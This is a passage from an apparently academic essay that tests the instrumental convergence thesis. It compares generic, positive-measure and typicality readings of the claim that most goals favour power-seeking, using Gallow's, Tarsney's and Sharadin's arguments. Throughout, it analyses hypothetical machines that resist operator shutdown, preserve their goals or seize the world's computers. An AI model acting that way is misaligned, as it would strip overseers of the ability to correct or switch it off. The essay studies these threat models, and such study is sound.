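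Sharadin makes a similar point about resources. For almost any goal, acting to acquire extreme levels of resources is better than acting to acquire none, but a machine will rarely have to choose between those two. We could even guarantee every machine a basic income so that it never had to. The claim that would give us reason to fear AI is that extreme levels are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, and Sharadin says this is false. A million dollars helps him no more than one dollar if he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, and it gets in his way if he wants to belong to the middle class.

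He has more difficulty with open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He accepts that having more resources may always be useful for such goals, but argues that this doesn't make it better to pursue more, because trying to get an extreme amount is harder than trying to get a moderate amount and can go wrong more disastrously.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. A world in which he has an extra dollar is no closer to one in which he has bought gum, so on this account resources don't promote that goal at all. This objection to Bostrom is weaker, because the account leaves out how means are ordinarily useful, by making success more likely. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with an account based on probability.

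Sharadin is right about comparison, but an argument for danger can accommodate his point. He rules out calling an aim convergent without naming the alternative. The pi machine's calculation already compared resisting with complying, and every favouring set also compares two acts. His counterexamples show that goals which don't call for extreme resources are easy to find, but not what share of goals are like that. He argues that Bostrom has the burden of showing that open-ended goals make up a large enough share of the goals a superintelligence might have.

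### A wide range of situations

Bostrom's definition covers a range of situations as well as a range of goals, so we have to measure both. The same goal can favour an aim in one situation and oppose it in another. We can illustrate this with the earlier machine, which has three possible outcomes: it takes over most of the planet, it runs on one rack in a laboratory, or its operators switch it off. Each goal is again a list of utilities for those outcomes, in that order.

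In the first column of the table, the machine is switched off permanently if it complies, and resisting leads to the three outcomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In the second column, these probabilities are the same, but the operators promise to keep the machine running in the laboratory if it complies. In the third, they make the same promise and have better security, which changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Each cell gives the score for resisting, then the score for complying.

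| Goal | Shutdown if it complies | Laboratory if it complies | Laboratory, with better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits above all (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.5 against 0: resists | 0.5 against 0.4: resists | 0.18 against 0.4: complies |
| Digits, with some concern for people (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.6 against 0.5: resists | 0.6 against 1: complies | 0.55 against 1: complies |
| Digits, with more concern for people (0, 1, 0.8) | 0.66 against 0.8: complies | 0.66 against 1: complies | 0.76 against 1: complies |

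The goals are the same in every column, but the number that favour resisting falls from two to one to none, so a share of goals means little unless we specify the situation.

Even if most goals favour an aim in most situations, few or none may favour it in the situation that machines actually face. Suppose there are ten goals and ten situations, and every goal favours seizing resources in every situation except the one machines face. Each goal then favours seizing resources in nine situations out of ten, but no machine with any of these goals will seize them. Conversely, nearly all goals might favour an aim in the situation machines face even if few goals favour it in most situations.

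Bostrom recognises that a machine's situation can change the answer. A machine that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals must consider how they might react, and he says we don't yet fully understand how this would affect its reasons. If a machine suspected that it lived in a simulation controlled by another superintelligence, what it had reason to do would depend on what it thought the simulation was for.

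It may not even be clear which of an agent's options counts as pursuing the aim. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that the claim might be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. If one option brings more money and another more political influence, we may not be able to predict which the agent will choose, even if we know it wants power.

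Gallow fixes the decision and varies only the desires. He says he has a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but knows of none for spreading them over all possible decisions. Some of his results hold for every decision a superintelligence could face. Applying the others requires substantive assumptions about which decisions it is likely to face.

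## The generic reading: an open and dense set of goals

To say that an aim serves most goals, we need a way to measure shares of goal space, and more than one way may look reasonable. Suppose each machine's goal is a single number between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to human welfare. Weights below 0.5 make up half the range. If we instead describe each machine by the square of its weight, the same machines fall below 0.25, which is only a quarter of the range.

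The generic reading avoids this problem because it needs only an idea of which goals are close together. Squaring the weights changes the size of a set but not whether it is open or dense. More generally, any homeomorphism (a continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse) preserves genericity, and *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* (2008) counts this as an advantage.

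### Open and dense sets

To make the earlier definitions exact, let two goals be within *r* of each other if their utilities for each outcome differ by less than *r*. A set of goals is open if, for each goal in it, there is some *r* greater than zero such that all goals within *r* of that goal are also in the set. It is dense if, for every possible goal and every *r* greater than zero, some goal in the set is within *r* of that goal. *The Baire Category Theorem*, a chapter of University of Waterloo course notes, states the same condition for any space with distances, saying that a set is dense if every ball, however small, contains a point of the set.

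The numbers strictly between 0.2 and 0.3 form an open set that isn't dense, because none of them is near 0.7. The fractions form a dense set that isn't open, because every fraction has irrational numbers as close to it as you like. The real numbers other than 0.5 form a set that is both open and dense.

These ideas belong to topology, which studies closeness and continuity without a measure of size. *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) traces the relevant notion of a small set to René Baire, who in 1899 defined sets "of first category". Each is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets, which Oxtoby describes as "full of holes". Baire proved that removing a set of first category from the line always leaves a dense set.

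Mathematicians later used the idea to describe typical behaviour in dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992) explain in *Prevalence* that a property is generic in this tradition if it holds everywhere in the intersection of some sequence of open dense sets. That intersection need not be open, so requiring an open and dense set is stricter, and it guarantees that the property still holds after small changes.

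### What is generic in a single choice

The next argument doesn't come from a published source, but it needs only the definitions above and the expected-utility rule. Suppose act A leads to outcomes 1 to *n* with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and act B leads to them with probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ. An agent with the goal *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) favours A exactly when

*u* · (*p* − *q*) = (*p*₁ − *q*₁)*u*₁ + … + (*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ)*u*ₙ > 0.

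We call this sum the margin. If we change every utility by less than *r*, the margin changes by less than *r* times the sum of the absolute differences |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. A positive margin therefore stays positive if *r* is small enough, so the goals that favour A form an open set. By the same reasoning, so do the goals that favour B. If at least one goal favours A and at least one favours B, then neither set is dense, because every goal close enough to a member of one set also belongs to that set.

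In the shutdown example, the margin for resisting is 0.3*u*₁ + 0.5*u*₂ − 0.8*u*₃, and changing each utility by less than *r* changes the margin by less than 1.6*r*. A machine with the goal (0, 1, 0.8) has a margin of −0.14, so it complies. A machine with any goal within 0.08 of this one also complies, because the margin can't rise by more than 0.128. This one goal therefore shows that favouring survival isn't generic here.

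The same is true of any choice between acts that lead to different lotteries over outcomes, since Gallow shows that for each act, some goals favour it. Adding a third act doesn't change this, because an agent that strictly prefers B to A still does so after a small enough change of goal, so A still isn't its best option.

The only generic property here is the much weaker one that the agent isn't indifferent between A and B. In the shutdown example, the indifferent goals satisfy 0.3*u*₁ + 0.5*u*₂ = 0.8*u*₃ and form a flat sheet through the cube. The goal (0, 1, 0.625) lies on this sheet. Lowering its last number by any amount makes the machine resist, and raising it by any amount makes the machine comply. *Linear differential-algebraic systems are generically controllable* (2020) proves more generally that, for any polynomial equations that don't hold everywhere, the points that aren't solutions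 form an open and dense set.

A defender of the generic reading couldn't make survival generic by excluding only a few goals like (0, 1, 0.8), on the grounds that they already include concern for people. The defender would have to exclude every goal that strictly favours complying. These goals fill a whole region of the cube, and removing them would make the claim true by stipulation.

### Favouring survival in some possible situation

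The weaker claim that a goal favours survival in at least one possible situation can be generic. Suppose any outcome can follow from either resisting shutdown or complying. A goal that doesn't value all outcomes equally ranks some outcome above another. If resisting is certain to bring about the better outcome and complying the worse one, an agent with that goal resists. The only exceptions are goals that give every outcome the same utility. These form the diagonal of the cube from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and the remaining goals form an open and dense set.

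But if we swap the two outcomes, the same agent complies. Any agent whose goal isn't indifferent to everything will therefore also prefer shutdown in some possible situation, and we could prove the same about humming a tune. Gallow makes a related point: if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful whatever you want, but so are birthday candles without drawbacks, and we don't conclude from this that a superintelligence will use birthday candles by default.

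Even this weaker claim depends on the assumption that the same outcome can follow from either act. Gallow calls a choice a "small world" decision if some outcome could result from more than one available act, and a "grand world" decision if none could. In a grand world decision, resisting and then proving a theorem is a different outcome from complying and then seeing someone else prove it, and an agent may care about the difference. He thinks grand world decisions are the right ones to consider, because real agents face them.

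A machine that wants above all to obey its operators might give every outcome in which it complies a utility of at least 0.8, and every outcome in which it resists a utility of at most 0.2. It would then have no reason to resist in any situation, even if each utility changed by less than 0.3. It follows from the definitions that favouring survival in some possible situation isn't generic once outcomes include what the machine did, though Gallow doesn't draw this conclusion.

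### Small changes of goal

Knowing that a set of goals is open is informative even if the set isn't dense. *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters* (Anderson and Zame, 2001) describes how economists use genericity to show that a desirable property holds in "typical" situations even if it fails in "knife-edge" ones. A knife-edge case depends on exact values and disappears if they change slightly. If the goals that make a machine dangerous form an open set, none of them is a knife-edge case.

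The Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrates why this matters. In the two-region example, the agent burns the people's region whenever *w*, the value it gives to each 1 there, is below 0.5. Raising *w* from zero to 0.1 therefore changes nothing, so a developer can't make this agent safe by improving its goal only slightly. If the agent burned the region only when *w* was exactly zero, giving it any concern for the region would remove the danger.

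Safe goals can be just as robust. An agent with *w* = 0.8 would leave the region alone even if the developer's estimate of *w* were wrong by 0.2. Openness therefore doesn't imply that small mistakes by developers lead to disaster.

How large an error is safe depends on how far the machine's goal is from the point where its preference changes. If a single break-in carries a 5% risk of detection, the theorem machine described earlier prefers the break-in to seizing all the world's computers only if its weight on not ruining people is above 0.04. A machine with a weight of 0.05 is safe, but an error of 0.02 could lower the weight to 0.03 and make the machine dangerous. Openness guarantees only that a strict preference survives small enough errors, which may be smaller than the errors developers actually make.

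Comparing these margins also requires a common scale. The lists (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.501, 0.5) describe the same agent, but changing each number by 0.001 can reverse the preferences in the second list and not in the first. One remedy is to rescale each list so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

If dangerous goals were dense as well as open, every safe goal would have dangerous goals arbitrarily close to it, and developers would have no margin for error, however precise they were. The half-space argument rules out density for any finite choice in which at least one goal strictly favours the safe act.

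### Generic sets can be very small

Even if the dangerous goals were open and dense, it wouldn't follow that a machine probably had one. Suppose again that a goal is a number between 0 and 1. We can list all the fractions in this range, beginning 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4. Around the *k*-th fraction, we place an open interval of length 0.01/2ᵏ, ignoring any part that falls outside the range. The intervals have lengths 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on.

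These intervals form an open set, because every point in an interval has a little room on both sides. The set is also dense, because it contains every fraction and there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. But its total length is at most 0.005 + 0.0025 + 0.00125 + … = 0.01. If a machine is dangerous only when its number lies in one of these intervals, and every number is equally likely, then the probability of danger is at most 1%, even though every stretch of the range contains dangerous numbers.

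Oxtoby uses intervals like these to prove that we can divide the line into two parts, one of first category and the other of total length zero. Each part is negligible by one standard and contains almost everything by the other. A less artificial example is the Liouville numbers, which are irrational numbers that fractions approximate extraordinarily well. They are the "general case" in Baire's sense, but the probability of picking one at random from an interval is zero.

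The two standards also lead to different conclusions in dynamical systems. Hunt and colleagues describe a system, studied by Vladimir Arnold, in which a point moves around a circle. Each step is a fixed angle *ω* plus a correction, *ε* sin *x*, where *x* is the point's current position. For any *ε* between 0 and 1, the angles *ω* that give the system a stable repeating cycle form an open and dense set. But the total length of this set approaches zero as *ε* does, so for small *ε* a randomly chosen angle is very unlikely to produce such a cycle.

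Sometimes the two standards lead to opposite predictions. Suppose we start with a complex number *z*, replace it with *e*ᶻ, and repeat. From a generic starting point, the sequence eventually comes as close as you like to every point in the complex plane. But for all starting points outside a set of zero area, the only points the sequence keeps approaching are on the real line. The second result describes what to expect from a randomly chosen starting point.

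Hunt and colleagues explain that generic sets are still useful for proving that something exists. Stefan Banach showed that some continuous functions have no slope at any point by proving that such functions are generic. A similar result about dangerous goals would show that they exist close to any goal a developer might choose, but not how likely the developer is to end up with one.

### Why the gap closes in finite models

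In the models of choice used so far, there is no gap between generic and probable. With finitely many outcomes and acts, the goals that favour an act are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. The goals outside this favouring set then form finitely many flat-sided pieces. If one of these pieces had any volume, it would contain a small ball of goals that are all outside the favouring set, so the favouring set couldn't be dense. If the favouring set is dense, every piece outside it must therefore have no volume. This argument doesn't apply to the set of small intervals around the fractions, because that set needs infinitely many intervals.

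Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Semi-algebraic functions have small subdifferentials*, state the general result for sets defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. They note that being generic and having full measure are "very different" in general but equivalent for these sets, where both mean that the points left out have a lower dimension than the whole space. *Continuity of set-valued maps revisited in the light of tame geometry* (2009) adds density to the equivalent conditions, so for these sets we don't need to check openness separately.

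In a finite model, then, a randomly chosen goal would belong to a generic favouring set with probability 1, as long as the distribution gave no probability to sets with zero volume. This would more than satisfy the typicality reading. But by the half-space argument, favouring survival in a given choice is generic only if no goal strictly favours the alternative.

The condition on the distribution matters too, because people can build machines whose goals lie exactly on a flat sheet. If a machine's utility depends only on the number of digits of pi, two outcomes with the same number of digits have the same utility, whatever colour the laboratory walls are. Such goals have no volume in a goal space that distinguishes the colours. If developers build only such machines, every machine is indifferent between painting the walls green and painting them blue, even though a generic goal ranks one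 above the other.

### Goals with infinitely many outcomes

A goal might also assign a utility to every possible temperature of the Earth, or to every possible fraction of its surface covered in computers. There are then infinitely many outcomes, so goal space has infinitely many dimensions. Anderson and Zame point out that the space of preferences that economists study has no equivalent of ordinary volume, even when there are only finitely many goods. Economists have therefore used topological versions of genericity that Anderson and Zame consider less compelling.

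Hunt and colleagues explain why ordinary volume has no useful equivalent in infinite-dimensional spaces. Like volume, the measure should stay the same when a set is shifted. Suppose that some ball has a finite measure. In an infinite-dimensional space, it has room for infinitely many separate balls, each with a quarter of its radius. These smaller balls are shifted copies of one another, so they all have the same measure, which must be zero because otherwise they would add up to infinity. In the spaces that mathematicians commonly use, a sequence of balls of this size can cover the whole space, so the whole space would have measure zero as well. The only alternative is that every ball has infinite measure, which is no use for comparing shares.

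Their substitute is prevalence. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) gives a convenient version of the definition. A set *S* is prevalent if we can choose a finite number of directions such that, from every starting point, moving by almost any combination of them lands us in *S*. The exceptions must have zero volume in the "probe space" that the directions span. If *S* is a prevalent set of goals, we can start with any goal, adjust it at random in the chosen directions, and end up in *S* with probability 1. In a finite-dimensional space, a prevalent set is a set of full measure.

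Anderson and Zame credit J. P. R. Christensen with proposing a notion of this kind in 1974. They adapt prevalence to economics, where the relevant set is often only a small part of the whole space. Goals whose utilities must lie between 0 and 1 present the same difficulty, since adjusting such a goal may push its utilities outside that range.

Prevalence gives the same answer as genericity for a choice between two acts, by an argument that again uses only the definitions. Ignoring the limits on utilities, let *h* be a goal that gives A and B different expected utilities. If we add *t* times *h* to any goal *u*, the difference in expected utility between A and B changes at a constant rate as *t* changes, so it is zero for exactly one value of *t*. The goals that are not indifferent between A and B therefore form a prevalent set. The goals that favour A do not, because Hunt and colleagues prove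 that every prevalent set is dense, and the goals that favour B form an open region containing no goals that favour A.

In other cases, according to *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence*, prevalence and genericity may lead to opposite conclusions. Hunt and colleagues recommend prevalence for describing how likely a property is. But prevalence can express only "almost every" and, for the sets left over, "almost none". In a finite goal space, neither a set with 10% of the volume nor one with 90% is prevalent, so prevalence can't distinguish between an aim that few goals favour and one that most goals favour.

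## The positive-measure reading: a share of goals above zero

On the positive-measure reading, a range of goals is wide if its share of goal space is above zero. We can't find that share by counting goals, because infinitely many goals favour each option in almost any choice.

Gallow proves this for any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences. In such a choice, act A makes some group of outcomes more likely than act B does. An agent that assigns one utility to every outcome in that group and a lower utility to every other outcome will favour A. Infinitely many pairs of utilities work, so infinitely many goals favour A, and the same method produces infinitely many that favour B.

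In the shutdown example, resisting gives the machine an 80% chance of staying on and complying gives it none. The lists (1, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) describe the same agent on two scales, and both favour resisting. There are also infinitely many different agents on each side, since for every *a* between 0 and 1, the list (1, *a*, 0) favours resisting and the list (0, *a*, 1) favours complying.

It is harder for an act to beat all its alternatives than to beat one. Suppose a machine must choose among six buttons. Five each deliver a different prize, and the sixth delivers one of those five at random. If the machine cares only about which prize it gets, no goal makes the sixth button its single best option, because the average value of the prizes can't exceed the value of the best one. But a machine that also cares how it got the prize might like surprises and so prefer the sixth button. Gallow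 proves that in any grand world decision, where no outcome can follow from more than one act, each act is better than all the others under infinitely many goals. To construct such a goal, we give every outcome of that act a high utility and every other outcome a low one.

He calls these results warm-up exercises, since the instrumental convergence thesis is about what an agent is likely to do. We can't infer likelihood from infinite numbers of goals. For example, there are as many numbers between 0 and 0.001 as between 0 and 1, because multiplying by 1,000 pairs each number in the first range with exactly one in the second.

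### Length, area and volume

A measure gives a set a size of zero or more, and the sizes of separate pieces add up to the size of the whole, even for an infinite sequence of pieces. Length, area and volume are measures. The set of numbers between 0 and 0.001 has a length of 0.001, even though it contains infinitely many numbers. A probability distribution is a measure that gives the whole space a size of 1.

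A set has positive measure if its size is above zero. Suppose we describe each machine by two numbers between 0 and 1, its concern for people and its concern for animals. The possible machines then fill a square with an area of 1. Those whose concern for people is below 0.001 form a strip with an area of 0.001, so they have positive measure. Infinitely many machines have exactly equal concern for people and animals, but they lie on the diagonal, which has an area of zero. We can cover the diagonal with 1,000 squares of side 0.001, which have a total area of 0.001, and with smaller squares we can make the total as small as we like.

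*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for reward-maximising agents. If two options differ, the goals that value them exactly equally have probability zero under any continuous distribution (one that gives no probability to sets with zero volume). In the shutdown example, the share of goals that favour resisting and the share that favour complying therefore add up to 1.

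The positive-measure reading excludes some claims. If the machine with six buttons cares only about prizes, the random button is among its best options only when all five prizes have the same utility, and goals that value the prizes equally have a share of zero. But nobody in this debate claims that survival or resources are useful only to agents that are exactly indifferent between outcomes.

Unlike openness, positive measure also doesn't guarantee that a preference survives small changes of goal. If we remove the tiny intervals around fractions described earlier from the range between 0 and 1, at least 99% of its length remains, but every remaining number has removed numbers arbitrarily close to it.

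### One goal is enough

For an ordinary choice between two acts, one example is enough to show that the share of goals is above zero. In the shutdown example, a paperclip maximiser might have the same utilities as the pi machine, (1, 0.4, 0). With those utilities, resisting scores 0.5 and complying scores 0.

Tarsney uses the fact that changing every utility by less than half the difference between two scores can't reverse the preference. Half the difference here is 0.25, so the machine still resists if its first utility is between 0.75 and 1, its second between 0.15 and 0.65, and its third between 0 and 0.25. These goals form a box with a volume of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 3% of the cube.

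The same argument shows that a positive share of goals favours complying. For the machine that wants its operators to get their way, with the goal (0, 0.3, 1), complying beats resisting by 0.65. Each utility can therefore change by up to 0.325 without making resisting better, and the goals within that range form a box that fills about 6.6% of the cube. So on the positive-measure reading, a wide range of goals favours resisting shutdown and another wide range favours accepting it.

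The guaranteed share can be much smaller than 3%. If there were 20 outcomes and the two scores still differed by 0.5, each utility could lie anywhere in a band at most 0.5 wide, so the box would have a volume of at most 0.5²⁰, less than one in a million. The true share might be far larger, but one example couldn't establish that.

It also depends on the distribution. Tarsney requires, among other conditions, that every region with positive volume has positive probability. On its own, this condition allows a distribution that puts all but a millionth of its probability on goals very close to perfect obedience and spreads the last millionth evenly over the cube. The paperclip box is then guaranteed only 3% of that millionth, or about three chances in a hundred million.

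Tarsney justifies the condition by arguing that someone ignorant of an agent's goals shouldn't rule any of them out in advance. This is reasonable, but it means the positive share follows almost directly from the assumption. If we rule out no region of goal space, that includes the region around a paperclip maximiser.

If no goals favour the other option, a positive share of goals is enough to make one option more likely. Suppose one option lets an agent do everything the other does, plus one more thing. Agents with no use for the extra ability are indifferent, and Tarsney assumes that they choose at random. If one agent in a thousand strictly prefers to have it, the probability of choosing the larger option is 0.001 + 0.999/2, or 50.05%. He uses this reasoning to prove that an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger option, but that option's lead over the other can be as small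 as the share of agents who strictly prefer it. He also acknowledges that real agents will rarely if ever face such a choice, because most acts close off some possibilities that others leave open.

### A lower bound that doesn't depend on an example

Gallow gives a more informative result. He assumes a grand world decision and a random draw of goals, with no outcome favoured in advance and each outcome's utility set independently. In a one-off choice between *n* acts, the agent then chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

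In the proof for three acts, A, B and C, A has a 50% chance of beating C under these assumptions. Learning that A beats C gives us some reason to think that A's expected utility is high, so its chance of also beating B is at least 50%. The chance that A beats both is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Each further act halves this lower bound.

An act can come very close to this minimum. Suppose A is equally likely to lead to any of thousands of outcomes, while B and C each lead to one outcome for certain. A's expected utility is an average of thousands of independent numbers, so it is nearly always close to the middle of the scale. A is the best act only if the utilities of B and C both fall below the middle, which happens about a quarter of the time.

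The bound doesn't depend on what the acts are. If a machine can seize the world's computers, ask its operators for more computers, or carry on with what it has, each option has a probability of at least 25%. The machine therefore has at least a 50% chance of choosing one of the last two, which are harmless. If two of the three options were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophic choice would be at least 50%.

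Describing the options more finely also lowers the bound. If we split "carry on" into carrying on silently and carrying on while humming, there are four acts, and the minimum for seizing the computers falls to 12.5%. With ten acts, it is about 0.2%.

Gallow extends the result to a series of choices if the agent can commit to a plan at the start. Three successive choices with three options each allow 27 sequences, so the minimum probability of any one sequence is about one in 67 million. Many of those sequences might involve seizing computers, and their true probabilities could be far higher. But the bound alone gives very little reason for reassurance or alarm about an agent that makes many decisions.

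### How large a share each conclusion needs

If the conclusion is only that danger can't be ruled out, any share above zero is enough. Strictly speaking, the share doesn't even have to be above zero, because an event with probability zero can still be possible. A dart thrown at a board lands on some exact point, although each point had probability zero beforehand. Tarsney makes the same distinction when he gives agents that are indifferent to everything a probability of zero without calling them impossible.

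To say that danger is too likely to ignore, we need a lower bound on its probability, such as 1%, and a view of what is at stake. Many people would ignore a 1% chance of rain, but few would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. If a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $1,000, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. If the loss is only $50, the chance has to be above 2%, so a 1% risk doesn't justify the precaution.

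The bound must also apply to the harm itself. Gallow's 25% is a minimum for choosing to seize the computers, and if only one attempt in 25 would succeed, the minimum for catastrophe is 1%. Also, not every attempt to gain power is an attempt at something catastrophic. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without trying to obliterate all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere.

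The conclusion that danger is probable requires a share far enough above half to allow for agents that fail or stop short of great harm. Gallow's lower bound is too low to establish this for any single act, because it is 50% with two acts and smaller with more.

Showing that an act is more likely than its alternatives isn't enough either. Gallow observes that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is still very unlikely to say it. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

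### Whether precaution can rest on a weaker conclusion

Tarsney cautiously concludes that, before deploying a new agent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. Even this conclusion requires more than a positive share of dangerous goals, because if the share were one in a billion, we could be extremely confident of safety. He reaches it by starting from a tendency among most possible goals. He isn't sure how much weight to give the argument, partly because it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove.

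The case for basing precaution on this conclusion is that developers have to decide whether to release a system before they know how it will behave. Delaying a safe system postpones its benefits, whereas releasing a dangerous one might be irreversible. If a delay loses 1 unit of value but would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the system is dangerous, it is worthwhile whether the risk is 5% or 60%. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He would be more interested to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

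One objection is that the lower bound needs a justification, and a bound based on ignorance of an agent's goals might not apply when we know something about them. Turner and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

If there is no lower bound, we can't decide whether to release a machine just from the possibility of catastrophe. Some goals would lead the machine to cause a catastrophe if its developers released it. Others would lead it to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill just as many people. By the argument from a single example, both sets of goals have a positive share. A rule against taking any chance of catastrophe would therefore forbid both releasing the machine and withholding it. To choose, we have to compare the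 sizes of the two risks.

We also need those sizes to decide how much a precaution is worth. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of it means eight expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. Preventing eight expected deaths might justify rebuilding a dangerous road junction, while preventing 80 million could justify delaying a valuable technology for years.

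## The typicality reading: most goals when nothing is known about them

The typicality reading depends on a probability distribution over goals. If we know nothing about the agent, the distribution should express our ignorance. But more than one distribution might seem to do this, and a goal that is typical under one may not be typical under another.

We also have to say how probable an act must be to count as typical. It could be more likely than any alternative, more likely than not, or nearly certain. Gallow gives an example of an agent that chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The 38% act is the most likely, but the agent will probably do something else. Gallow is willing to call an act convergent in a weak sense if its probability is greater than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of acts. The 38% act meets that standard, but if it were the only dangerous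 act, danger would still not be probable.

### What physicists mean by typical

Statistical physics provides an example of a successful typicality claim. A gas released in one corner of a box spreads out. Some arrangements of its molecules would keep it in the corner, but they are a tiny share of the possible arrangements. *Probability as typicality* explains that such exceptions can be very numerous as long as their measure is very small.

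*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) defines a feature as typical if the share of cases that have it is almost 1, and gives 1 − 10⁻²⁰⁰ as the kind of share possible in a system with about 10²⁰ parts. A share like this doesn't depend much on how we weight the cases. If we gave the exceptions a million times more weight, their share would still be only about 10⁻¹⁹⁴. But if survival serves 60% of goals, doubling the weight of the other 40% would make them the majority, with about 57% of the total. The paper accordingly treats a value such as 1/3 as meaningless for a measure whose only purpose is to express "most".

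Even in physics, the choice of measure needs a defence. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) cites only one earlier paper that attempts a defence, and calls its own proposal tentative. We also have to specify which feature we are interested in. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) illustrates this with coin tosses. Any exact sequence of a thousand tosses is extremely improbable, but nearly all sequences have roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, and are typical in that respect.

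### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's ignorance distribution assigns a utility to each way the world might turn out and satisfies three conditions. We expect the same utility from every outcome. Each outcome's utility is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much the agent values some outcomes gives us no information about how much it values the others. A uniform distribution over the cube of goals used earlier satisfies all three.

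His Proposition 3 is that, under these conditions, a random agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two acts A and B. This is because every goal has an equally likely mirror image, found by subtracting each utility from 1, which reverses the agent's preference. In the shutdown example, the pi machine's goal is (1, 0.4, 0), and its mirror image is (0, 0.6, 1). The pi machine scores resisting 0.5 higher than complying, and a machine with the mirror-image goal scores it 0.5 lower. Exactly half of the cube therefore favours resisting, even though resisting gives the machine an 80% chance of staying on and complying gives it none.

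In a one-off choice, no single act can be more than 50% likely to be the best, because it has to be better than every alternative and has only a 50% chance of being better than any given one. "Resisting shutdown" can still be more than 50% likely to be best if it covers several of the available acts, but then the probability depends on how many acts we count.

Some acts are still more likely to be chosen than others. Gallow's Proposition 4, which applies only to grand world decisions, adds the assumption that the utilities follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve). The agent is then more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each of the act's outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71.

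An act with many possible outcomes usually has an expected utility near the middle of the scale. Acts with one certain outcome are more often very good or very bad, and agents choose the very good ones. Suppose an agent has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are coin tosses. The certain act is best with probability 36.6%, and each coin toss with probability 31.7%. If the other two acts each had a hundred equally likely outcomes instead, the certain act's probability would rise to 47.8%.

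Gallow sees no general connection between leaving less to chance and the aims on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may become less able to predict its later choices. If an agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its death. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back.

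### Keeping goals and keeping options

Gallow considers two ways of making decisions that involve several steps. A "resolute" agent chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its next step based on that prediction.

Suppose a sophisticated agent can either keep its goals and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new goals that will make it choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are that it keeps its goals and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the utilities of all three are independent and have the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The agent changes its goals only if the last outcome is the best, so it keeps them with probability 2/3.

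This supports Bostrom's claim about goal integrity, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But the agent favours keeping its goals here only because doing so leaves it two outcomes to choose from. If its operators responded to a refusal by giving it *b* automatically, each option would have one outcome, and the probability of keeping its goals would fall to one half.

The same reasoning favours acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for ten days. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it waits until the tenth day, it gets the last prize. A sophisticated agent works backwards. On day nine it will take the better of the last two prizes, so on day eight waiting is worth as much as the better of those two. Repeating this step back to day one shows that waiting then is worth as much as the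 best of the other nine prizes. If all ten utilities are independent and have the same distribution, the agent takes the first prize only if it is the best of the ten, so it waits with probability 9/10. With a thousand prizes, the probability would be 99.9%.

A bias can therefore be strong enough to make one step nearly certain. A commenter on a draft that Gallow posted online argues that this limits what Proposition 3 can show, because the proposition compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about what agents do first. In the game with prizes, for example, an agent is as likely to prefer "take the first prize" to "wait, then take the second" as the reverse, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

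But keeping options open is different from staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If it can play up to ten times, it has eleven plans, from never pulling the trigger to pulling it ten times. All but the first begin with pulling the trigger, so a resolute agent that was equally likely to choose any plan would pull it at least once with probability 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that chose to pull it ten times would have a 16% chance of surviving. The bias against chance would lower the 91% somewhat, but Gallow concludes that the agent is still much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

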